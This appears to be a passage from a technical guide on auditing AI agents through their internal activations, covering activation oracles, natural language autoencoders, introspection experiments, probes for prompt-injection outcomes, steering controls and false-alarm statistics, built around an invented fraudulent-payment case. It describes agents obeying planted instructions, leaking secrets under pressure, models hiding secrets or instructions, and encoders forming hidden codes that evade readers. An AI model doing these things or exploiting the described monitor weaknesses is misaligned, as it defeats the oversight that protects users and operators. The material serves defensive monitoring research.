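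### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of several models to answer questions about the originals' activations. An auditor writes a prompt with one placeholder for each saved vector, followed by the question:

```
Layer 16: ? ? ? Has the user changed which invoices count as approved?
```

After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each saved vector v to the vector h at its placeholder, rescaled to the length of h:

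```
new h = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖
```

If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 2), the software scales v to (0, 5) and adds it to h to get (3, 9). The oracle then writes its answer as ordinary text.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a hidden system prompt, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the tokens that the vectors came from, a task that requires no labels. Training took 10 hours of H100 time for an 8-billion-parameter model.

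The main tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep a secret. One group of these models gave hints about a word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed a hidden instruction, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. The oracles were not trained on any activations from fine-tuned models, so they had learned something fairly general. An auditor can use an oracle to test for any property that can be put as a question, without first collecting labelled examples.

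### When the oracle only recovers the text

An oracle can often recover the nearby words from a vector and answer from those words alone. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion. The answer may be correct, but an auditor could have found it in the transcript.

An earlier version of the same work, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested for this with pairs of maths problems, one complete and one with a necessary fact missing. It used 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's reasoning about both versions of a problem, where the words were identical but the model's internal state should have differed. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified the missing information. In another test it kept predicting "10" and "12" as the answers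 to arithmetic problems, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. Another model judged 49.4% of the oracle's answers about reasoning problems to be vague or generic.

One result in the same post suggests that oracles can detect information in activations that is not apparent from the text. The researchers added a weak "pirate" vector to a model's activations, which barely changed its writing. A language model that read the output did not detect the change, but the oracle did.

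Some of the poor results came from how researchers read the answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that oracles based on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for flattery, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated cases with flattery from those without it well, with an AUC of 0.83. An auditor should therefore compare these scores with those from ordinary sessions rather than rely on the written answer.

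The wording of the question also affects the results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording raised or lowered scores by about 10 percentage points. For example, they changed "Why did the assistant answer with this?" to "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" They had trained on a single narrow dataset, which probably made the problem worse. Still, an auditor should write several versions of a question before seeing any answers, and report the results for all of them.

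Asking the same question repeatedly also helps. In Bauer and colleagues' secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence and found that agreement among 20 answers was the best calibrated for free text. However, agreement can't reveal a mistake that an oracle makes consistently, such as always answering "10".

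It also helps to run the oracle with no activations, to see whether it can answer without them. When researchers asked about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, because it had learned the facts in its own training. No oracle could have learned the Kestrel rule in training, but it could guess the rule from a question that mentions approved invoices.

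### How an NLA learns to describe activations

An NLA has no question to guess from. It consists of two language models, both built from the model under study:

- **The verbalizer** is a full copy. A fixed prompt asks it to describe a vector, and the software inserts the activation where one token's vector would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.
- **The reconstructor** is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned matrix and offset convert its last vector into an estimate of the original activation.

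The reconstructor sees nothing except the description, so the description has to contain enough information to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the squared distance between the original h, rescaled to length one, and the reconstruction ĥ:

```
ĥ    = reconstructor(description of h)
loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²
```

An unmodified copy of a language model writes nonsense when given a middle-layer activation in place of a word, because it has never received one as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 write down what a language model might be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activations from the summaries.

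The main training then repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of activations, mostly from ordinary text.
2. Have the verbalizer write descriptions of them. For the open models, it writes several for each activation.
3. Run each description through the reconstructor and measure the squared error.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions with small errors.
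5. Adjust the reconstructor so that its estimates move closer to the original activations.

A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The loss does not require descriptions to be readable or true.

### Fraction of variance explained

Researchers report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE). It compares the NLA's error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

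```
FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean)
```

Take two activations of length one, whose mean is (0, 0):

| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.40 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | (−0.96, 0.28) | 0.08 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **0.24** | **1** |

The FVE is 1 − 0.24/1 = 0.76. Perfect reconstruction would give 1, and guessing the mean would give 0.

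The warm start alone typically reached an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and the finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6–0.8. The formula compares only vectors, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the description is true. FVE also isn't a good way to rank NLAs for different models. The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of five tests of what its descriptions revealed.

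### Known answers, paraphrases and features

Those five tests used activations whose content the researchers knew in advance. A grader saw only the description and answered a question about the source. Scores rose during training on all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly, as when the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86% on classification questions. A language model that read the original text would probably have scored highly on all five tests, so they are better for comparing NLAs than for showing that NLAs are needed.

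A verbalizer and a reconstructor trained together could also develop a hidden code, in which word order or punctuation carries information that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Two other changes reduced the FVE substantially, but they shortened the descriptions or removed contradictory statements, so some loss was inevitable.

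The descriptions also agreed well with the features that sparse autoencoders found in the same activations. This is only moderately reassuring. If a feature stands for "historical records" and the description names a particular king, their agreement on the broad concept is little evidence that the name is correct.

### Invented details

Verbalizers confabulate, which means they invent specific claims and state them as fact. Given a text about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA wrote that the text mentioned a source called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which it didn't. As is usual, the NLA got the theme right but the detail wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* quotes accuracy rates for this NLA of 64% for claims about themes, 28% for claims about named entities, and 24% for claims about other details.

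Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims which appeared at several positions were more often true. So if the descriptions of eight of the ten tokens before the Kestrel payment mention a supplier with prior approval, that claim deserves much more weight than one that appears only once. An amount or invoice number in the same descriptions could easily be invented, but the auditor can check it against the transcript.

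The NLAs that Anthropic released for open models are worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare the NLAs' claims with the source text. Depending on the NLA, the text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims. For a text about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave the real name as "Kristopher Ellis" and then as "Tracy Ellzell". The descriptions still contained a lot of information. From the description alone, a judge picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time.

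Researchers disagree about whether more training helps. The false-claim rate for the Claude models stayed roughly flat, but when Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the FVE rose. The difference may come from the models or the judges.

All these rates concern claims about the text. A claim such as "the agent treats this supplier as trusted" could be true of the model's internal state even if no sentence in the transcript supports it. Auditors most want to check claims of this kind, and nobody has measured how often they are wrong.

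### What a good reconstruction leaves unchecked

Suppose a description reads "a company is paying an approved supplier, Falcon Ltd". If replacing "Falcon" with "Kestrel" barely changes the reconstruction, training hardly rewarded the verbalizer for getting the name right.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran this kind of test on 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. He replaced one claim at a time with a false one and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. The replacement made a detectable difference for only about 2% of the claims. The true share is probably higher, since a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the reconstruction score changed little when Dingeto paraphrased the text and fell sharply when he masked the content words, so it seems to depend mostly on the gist.

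*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reaches a similar conclusion by training an NLA whose warm start used false summaries written by Claude. This NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. The normal NLA's figure was also low, at 7.6%, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. A more encouraging experiment added "Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, and training removed the sentence completely within 100 steps. Training for reconstruction therefore removes text that carries no information, but it can keep false text that helps with reconstruction.

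False text can even serve as a code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose contents he knew exactly, and in all five standard runs the reconstructor came to rely on some false wording. For example, a verbalizer might write "mirror" whenever the story contained a lamp. The paraphrase tests on Claude would probably miss such a code, because a French translation would still mention a mirror. Dingeto exposed the codes by switching to a separately trained reconstructor, which made far less use of the false wording.

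Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more broadly, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that a description can contain enough to identify an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does. The original paper has some evidence against this. In one experiment, researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number under a system prompt that rewarded even ones. They edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model then chose odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection, but not that the state was a "belief" about rewards, since a representation of the instructions could have the same effect. For most audits the causal connection is what matters, so an auditor can leave the word "belief"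 out of the report.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) is the closest thing to a reply. Mossing also worked on the original NLAs. Bazzani and Mossing don't dispute that false claims are common, but they added a short final stage of training in which a language model judge rewards claims that the text supports and penalises those that the text contradicts. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. Using the reward throughout training made them vague. The reward can't directly correct claims about the model's reasoning, because the judge has only the text to check them against.

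Two of their other findings partly support the critics. Some abilities, such as identifying the method a model used on a maths problem, got worse with long training even as the reconstructions improved. No change to the NLA made it better at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Comparing replays with and without the Kestrel rule is therefore a better test of the rule's influence than using a verbalizer.

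Lek and colleagues point to a different problem with the loss. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve and the verbalizer gets no reward. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor cleans up a noisy copy of the activation, and the description "horizontal" helps it do so. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in confabulation.

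*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a description with some false claims can still help a monitor choose between competing explanations, if the claims that distinguish them are true. An NLA is therefore more useful to an auditor who has two specific explanations for the Kestrel payment than to one who hopes to find the answer in a single description.

### Asking the model about itself

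Asking the agent why it paid would be much simpler, but the agent can read its own transcript, so it may give a sensible explanation without access to the state that produced the payment.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out conditions for a genuine report by a model about its internal state. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and the model must not have inferred it from its own earlier output. The model must also have registered something about its state before reporting it, a condition the experiments test only indirectly.

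To create states with known content, the researchers injected vectors for specific concepts into Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. They made one vector by subtracting the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters. When they injected it, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting before the injection had affected its visible output.

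At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one. A "yes" in this experiment was therefore good evidence of an injection, but a "no" did very little to rule one out. The correct reports also contained details the researchers couldn't verify, such as a description of the thought as "overly intense". Injected vectors are artificial, so the success rate for states that arise naturally could be quite different.

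In another experiment, which is closer to an audit, the researchers put the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, and in the next turn Claude called it an accident. When they also injected a "bread" vector into the activations from before the reply, Claude wrongly accepted the word as intentional. Its account of its own intentions therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state.

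Whether translating activations works better than prompting a model depends on the model and the question. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B about an essay writer's native language and similar properties, using 32 phrasings of each question. It was nearly always more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its activations than when it read the text. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did well from the text alone. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle scored 59% on the models with a hidden instruction, but prompting tricks that got the model to reveal its secret worked better.

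Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to use an NLA instead of asking the model a follow-up question. The model may detect something only while answering, and its answer may be dishonest. An NLA's verbalizer receives only one activation, which reduces the first problem. But the verbalizer might still combine several clues into a conclusion that the original model never reached, as Anthropic warns about oracles.

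Researchers can also train models to report on themselves. Activation oracles come close to this, because they usually start as copies of the model they read. Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to explain their own computations, and Bauer and colleagues group this approach with oracles and NLAs.

### Running costs and the choice of tokens

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, which makes it far more expensive than a probe.

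| What the NLA describes | Activations | Tokens it has to write |
|---|---|---|
| The last token before each of 20 actions | 20 | 10,000 |
| The last ten tokens before each action | 200 | 100,000 |
| Every token of a 10,000-token session | 10,000 | 5 million |
| Every token of a million such sessions | 10 billion | 5 trillion |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Describing the last ten tokens before each action is feasible for a session under investigation, and lets the auditor check which claims recur. For live traffic, an operator could run probes on everything and send only the suspicious positions to a verbalizer. Oracles usually write shorter answers, but even one answer takes more compute than the original activation did.

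Averaging neighbouring activations and describing the average would also save money. Bazzani and Mossing found that this works when the relevant information is present throughout the averaged activations. Signs that a model represented its own text as made up became easier to find as the window grew, until the window extended past the invented passage. The secret words were easiest to read at the start of the reply, and averaging diluted them. It would probably also dilute a representation that forms just before a payment.

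Someone also has to train the NLA before it can be used. The main stage of training for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s. An operator may not need to train a new one after every update. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned versions of the original models, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

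A standard NLA reads a single layer, so the operator has to save that layer or recompute it by replay. The Claude NLAs in the main tests read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, which would be about layer 21 in a 32-layer model. The sample record stops at layer 20, so an operator could either add layer 21 to the record or train the NLA on layer 20. Bazzani and Mossing's multilayer version reads 28 layers of Qwen3-8B at once. Saving those layers would take about 224 KB per token, or 4.5 MB for a session with 20 actions.

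## Testing whether a reading is right

Suppose a probe gives the Kestrel session a high score for "about to pay a fraudulent invoice", and the agent does pay. The payment doesn't prove the reading right, because the probe may only have detected that the user's message mentioned approved invoices. If so, it might give the same score to an agent that reads the message and refuses. An auditor can find out with a series of checks, preferably starting with the ones that take the least work, since a reading that fails early doesn't need the rest.

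Most of the evidence concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent reads. The Kestrel case has much the same structure, in that a piece of text enters the context and the agent may or may not act on it.

### Confirming the input

The auditor first confirms that the vectors came from the exact prefix, not a reconstructed prompt, and from a point before the action. Sinha found that some early capture prompts already contained the proposed tool call and information about the attack. A probe could detect these directly, which inflated the results. The auditor can quickly catch such leaks by searching the prompt for the command, its result and any labels added by the analyst's own software.

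### Presence and commitment

Sinha's main experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office software and other applications for agents. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters worked through 280 cases of three steps each and chose its tool call at the third step. Forty cases had no planted instructions. In the other 240, the agent read planted instructions and then made an unsafe tool call in 141 and a safe one in 99.

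Developers often train a monitor to separate the unsafe cases from all the others. A probe trained this way raised these alarms before the third step:

| Case | Cases flagged |
|---|---|
| Planted instructions, unsafe call | 141 of 141 |
| Planted instructions, safe call | 99 of 99 |
| No planted instructions | 18 of 40 |

The probe mostly detected what Sinha calls exposure, the presence of planted instructions in the context. It was poor at detecting commitment, where the agent goes on to make the unsafe call itself. The first row alone would wrongly suggest that the probe predicted unsafe actions perfectly.

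The usual measure for such comparisons is the AUC, also written AUROC because the curve is called the receiver operating characteristic. It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half:

```
AUROC = P(positive scores higher) + ½ P(equal scores)
```

If two unsafe cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two safe ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the unsafe case scores higher in three of the four unsafe-safe pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Sinha's probe had an AUROC of 1.000 for exposure and 0.672 for commitment.

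An AUROC can also rise without any improvement in the probe if the test set includes more clean cases. A detector could simply give 1 to every exposed case and 0 to every clean one. On Sinha's 280 cases, it would rank each unsafe case above the 40 clean ones and tie it with the 99 safe exposed ones, for an AUROC of (40 + 49.5)/139 = 0.64. With 400 clean cases, the AUROC would be 0.90, although the detector still couldn't distinguish an agent that complies from one that doesn't.

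Sinha then retrained the probes on exposed cases only, so that presence no longer separated the two groups. The best probe reached 0.853 for commitment. For Kestrel, the equivalent training data would be sessions that all contain a message about pre-approved invoices. The agent would have paid in some of them and asked for confirmation in others.

### Comparing with the text alone

A text classifier with no access to the model's activations scored 0.855 on the same cases. It used TF-IDF, which counts words and word pairs and gives more weight to rare ones. The 95% interval for the difference between the two scores runs from −0.054 to 0.050, so neither method was measurably better.

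Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, explains why activations can't contain any extra information if the auditor has the complete input. Fixed weights compute the activation A from the visible input O, so A adds nothing about the outcome Y once O is known:

```
A = f(O), so I(Y; A | O) = 0
```

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one quantity from another. In practice, a probe can still outperform a simple text classifier, because the model has already processed the text in ways the classifier would have to learn from scratch. The probe did not outperform the classifier in Sinha's experiment.

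Because word statistics predict the action as well as the probe does, the probe's score is no evidence that the model internally represented what it was about to do. The tie doesn't show that the model lacked that representation, either. In the Kestrel case, an auditor with such a probe could say that sessions like this one usually end in a payment, but not that the model had already decided to pay.

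The text classifier has to be a good one. In Sinha's experiment, the probe scored 0.795 on new user tasks and a TF-IDF classifier scored 0.780. A simpler text classifier scored only 0.673, and comparing the probe with that one alone would have suggested that activations had a clear advantage.

A text-based baseline should learn from the same examples as the probe. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) studied agents while a colleague agent pressed them for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret. On Qwen3-32B, a probe identified the call that leaked the secret with an AUROC of 0.98, while a commercial text monitor with no training on the task scored 0.75. A word-based classifier trained on the same labelled calls as the probe scored 0.96, so most of the probe's lead over the monitor came from its training examples.

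A classifier can sometimes do well on a test for injections without using the words in the conversation. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained one on seven numbers, such as the position in the conversation and the length of the tool outputs. It scored 0.91–0.98 on a standard test. Ordinary probes scored slightly better, but they also flagged a median of 80% of injection-free cases from the same point in the same task, and 98% of harmless messages in the injection's formatting. Adding both kinds of case to the training data reduced these false alarms to 17% and 11%. This fix takes little effort and would suit the Kestrel probe too.

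Images need a similar control. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, tested an agent that reads screenshots. Their probe detected malicious banners with an AUC of 0.998, but they couldn't show that it distinguished them from gibberish banners of the same size. There were only 20 test sessions, so the probe may have had some ability to tell the two apart.

Activations still helped in one of Sinha's comparisons, detecting exposure, where the probe scored 1.000 and the best text classifier scored 0.908. Activations are also the only option when the auditor has the vectors but the text is missing or redacted.

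### New tasks and wording

The retrained monitors lost accuracy in different ways when Sinha moved them to new material:

| Monitor | Original test | New user tasks | New attack templates | New application (travel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 0.853 | 0.795 | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| Nearest-centroid probe | 0.763 | 0.747 | 0.756 | 0.837 |
| TF-IDF text classifier | 0.855 | 0.780 | 0.794 | 0.717 |

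Among the probes, the logistic probe did best on data like its training data, but it was close to chance on new attack templates. The centroid probe, which only compares a vector with the average of each group, transferred better. It beat the text classifier on the travel application, but that test contained only 15 unsafe cases. With both new sets combined, the two scored 0.724 and 0.723. These results are weak evidence that activations may transfer slightly better than text in some settings.

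Small changes to the text can also change a reading. David, Fomin and LeVi found in *Latent Undertow* that an ordinary typo rotates the direction a probe reads by 43–56 degrees at the affected token. The effect mostly fades within about ten tokens, so a probe that reads a single position near the typo is the most vulnerable.

The auditor should also change a fact that ought to change the score, and check that the score changes. When Raghav replayed calls that had leaked a secret, this time under a rule that allowed the agent to share it, the typical score stayed the same. The probe was detecting that the agent was about to disclose the secret, not that it was breaking a rule. A probe for fraudulent payments might likewise flag every payment, including those to suppliers the company had approved.

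### Why published results conflict

Fomin, David and LeVi (2026) reported three negative results for probes meant to predict an agent's unsafe actions. As Sinha describes their work, one direction separated their constructed examples with an AUC of 1.000. But it fired in none of 143 contexts from just before the model's reply and none of 342 other cases with a prefilled reply, although the model then acted unsafely. Their best probe for future behaviour reached 0.801. They concluded that such probes detect the situation rather than the action.

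*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) reports a readout that distinguishes an unauthorised action from the same action done with permission, before the agent writes the tool call.

Sinha suggests that the choice of training examples explains much of the conflict. Probes trained on the usual contrast detected the situation, as Fomin and colleagues found, while the same types of probe trained on exposed cases predicted the action. This explanation is plausible, but Sinha didn't test it on Fomin and colleagues' data, and the failures differed. Fomin and colleagues' direction missed every unsafe case, while Sinha's first probe flagged every exposed one.

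Timing could be another reason. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed agents up to the moment they read an injection, then continued each run several times from that same state. For a Qwen3 model without written reasoning, 91% of the variation in outcomes was between starting states, so it was already fixed when the model read the injection. With reasoning on, that share fell to 62%. A probe at that moment can't predict the part that depends on what the model writes next. In the first fifth of the reasoning, probes that followed it did no better than text classifiers.

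These reruns also allow a stricter test of commitment that compares only runs starting from the same state. A monitor that detects only the situation must score exactly 0.5 on this test. Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o read the first 30% of the agent's reasoning in a set of banking cases. It scored 0.58 when they pooled the cases but 0.52 when they compared only runs from the same state, so it was recognising risky situations but could barely predict which runs would go wrong.

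### Changing the representation

A reading can pass all the earlier checks even if the representation has no effect on the model's action, as was sometimes true of the word grid. To test whether a representation affects the action, the auditor changes it during a replay. Ablation removes a direction or a component such as an attention head, and steering adds a direction. In the Kestrel replay, the auditor might subtract the direction for "approved" just before the payment command and measure how far the probability of "pay" falls.

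A large fall isn't enough to show that a reading is right, because a hard push in any of many directions can change an output. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares function vectors for the right task with other vectors of the same length. In a Llama model, the right vector had an effect of 0.824 on a normalised scale, and the others ranged from −0.316 to 0.085. In a Qwen model, the right vector scored 0.544, but three of the comparison vectors scored between 0.612 and 0.665. A random vector scored 0.175, so an auditor who used only random vectors as a control would have wrongly concluded that the effect was specific to the right vector. For Kestrel, better controls would be directions for related concepts, such as "urgent" or "supplier".

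Steering can be specific when researchers choose the settings carefully. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.124 in the intended behaviour, and gains near zero for three sets of vectors used as controls. The first set matched the real vectors in length, the second came from examples with shuffled labels, and the third disturbed unrelated prompts as much as the real vectors did.

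The effect of a vector can also depend on which answer the model already favours. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a vector that was built to favour correct answers in Gemma 3 4B, but favoured the wrong answer whenever the model had initially given that answer more probability. If the Kestrel agent was already leaning towards "pay", an "approved" vector might make "pay" more likely just by strengthening the leading option. The auditor could test for this by trying the vector on cases where the agent leans towards "hold".

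Applying a vector too strongly breaks the model. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), vectors at a strength of 0.3 shifted the reading of their own concept in the intended direction for 48 of 53 concepts on a 32-billion-parameter model. At 1.3, one type of vector produced text in which 94% of the words were connectives such as "So" and "Therefore". An agent in that state wouldn't pay the invoice because it couldn't do anything useful. The auditor should therefore try several strengths and check that the agent can still do unrelated tasks.

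An edit can create an unnatural state even when it uses values from ordinary runs. Suppose all natural activations lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that several common methods push activations outside their natural range. Some of these edits are harmless, but others can activate pathways that the model never normally uses and produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

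Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models and tested how easy it is to detect edits that work through them. How unusual the edited vector looked was a poor guide. Their own test, based on activity in later layers, was much better but missed some kinds. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on abnormal activity of the kind their test can detect. In one Qwen setting, where they deliberately kept the search away from the main causal direction, the share was about 30%. An auditor who selects a direction because it changes the answer should be more suspicious than one who fixed the direction beforehand.

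Interventions can also miss a real cause. Suppose one attention head adds 2 to the score for "pay", and a backup head adds 1.5 if the first stops working. Removing the first head lowers the score by only 0.5, so it looks unimportant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures this effect in GPT-2 small, which has eight known backup heads for one well-studied task. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone identified these backups little better than chance (an AUC of 0.60). Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed gave an AUC of 0.94.

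*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent self-repair comes from counterweights already active in the intact model rather than from backups. In the Kestrel example, a second head might always subtract three-quarters of what the first adds. Their net contribution would then be 0.5, and removing the first head would lower the score by 0.5, as it would if the second head were a backup. Removing both heads distinguishes the two cases, because the score falls by 2 if the second head is a backup and by 0.5 if it is a counterweight.

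A failed steering attempt is also weak evidence that a concept played no part. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes cases where a model represented a concept but adding the concept's direction had no effect, because the direction didn't line up with the model's output.

### Repeating with a second method

The second method should be able to fail for different reasons than the first. Running the session with and without the user's rule complements editing the activations well because it leaves the model in a natural state, although it can't show which representation carried the rule. The auditor has to repeat each version, since Jia and colleagues found that two runs of the same reasoning agent gave the same outcome only 65–94% of the time.

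With invented numbers, the result for Kestrel might look like this:

| Version, 20 runs each from just before the payment | Runs that pay |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 |
| User's rule replaced with a neutral sentence | 1 |
| Rule kept, "approved" direction removed | 4 |
| Rule kept, "urgent" direction removed at the same strength | 17 |

The first two rows show that the rule mattered, and the last two suggest that it worked largely through the representation of approval. If removing "urgent" had also cut the payments to 4, the auditor would have learned very little from the edit.

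Two methods can agree because they share a flaw. For example, a probe and a text classifier trained on the same badly chosen examples will both detect exposure. Methods can also disagree because one is weak. Sinha predicted commitment from NLA descriptions, which often contain invented details, with an AUROC of 0.570 using one description per activation and 0.704 using three. Predicting from the underlying activations gave 0.853, so a blank or misleading description wouldn't show that the probe is wrong.

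### Stating the false-alarm rate

Take a detector with 90% recall, meaning that it catches 90% of bad sessions, and a 1% false-alarm rate. If one session in 10,000 is bad, a million sessions give:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Ordinary sessions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (0.9%) are correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

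A second detector with the same rates would raise the correct share to about 45% if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, which is a big assumption. When Raghav required a probe and a text monitor to agree before stopping an agent, the best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking episodes, while the probe alone caught 10 at the same limit on false stops.

The same alarm is much more likely to be correct in an investigation, where there is already other evidence of a problem. If that evidence makes it an even chance that the Kestrel session was bad, an alarm from this detector raises the probability to 98.9%, because bad sessions are 90 times as likely to set it off. But the 1% false-alarm rate must be measured on sessions that resemble the suspicious one. Sinha's first probe flagged every exposed case, safe or unsafe, so its alarms could not distinguish safe exposed cases from unsafe ones.

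A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. Gao tested a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 that caught none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Other monitors in the same test, set to allow 10%, raised false alarms in 19–20% of cases. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that no threshold could bring one text monitor's false alarms down to 1%, because it gave at least 4.6% of clean steps the top score or refused to assess them.

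The report should state whether the false-alarm rate is per call or per session. At 1% per call, an ordinary session with 20 calls has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm if the calls are independent. Raghav's probe, set to flag about 5% of calls, raised at least one alarm in 59% of the episodes in which the agent never leaked.

Low rates also take a lot of data to establish. Gao gives the smallest number of independent ordinary cases, m, that can support a threshold with a false-alarm rate of at most r, at 95% confidence:

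```
m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − r)
```

To claim with 95% confidence that a probe's false alarm rate is below 5%, an auditor needs to test it on at least 59 ordinary sessions and see no false alarms. The minimum is 299 sessions for a rate of 1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%, so an auditor who saw no false alarms in 50 sessions can't claim a rate below 1%.

### From "decodable" to "caused the action"

Gao distinguishes between decoding a property, predicting it better than a text-based comparison can, and running a reliable alarm. Gao treats causal effects separately, but an auditor investigating one incident needs a scale that includes them. A representation can cause an action even if a text classifier predicts the action as well as a classifier that reads the representation, so equal accuracy doesn't rule out any of the claims below.

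| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The information is decodable | A probe or lens finds it in exact inputs from before the action, on cases absent from the training data | The word grid |
| The reading is specific | It separates matched cases that differ only in the property | Kale and Vishwanath's retrained probes, in familiar applications |
| The reading predicts the action | It separates agents that acted from agents that didn't after the same exposure, including on new tasks | Sinha's retrained probe |
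| The representation affects this kind of action | Editing it changes the action more than comparable edits do, at a strength that leaves other abilities intact | Swapping "spider" for "ant" |
| The representation caused this action | In repeated replays of the session itself, editing it usually prevents the action, control edits don't, and removing the text behind it has the same effect | The invented Kestrel replays |

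## Audits that used internal state, step by step

The Kestrel replays are invented, but Anthropic has published several real investigations that used a model's activations. Most began when someone noticed odd behaviour in a transcript. The investigators read the activations to form an explanation and then tested it with a second method. How much they could conclude depended mainly on that test.

### The rigged calculator

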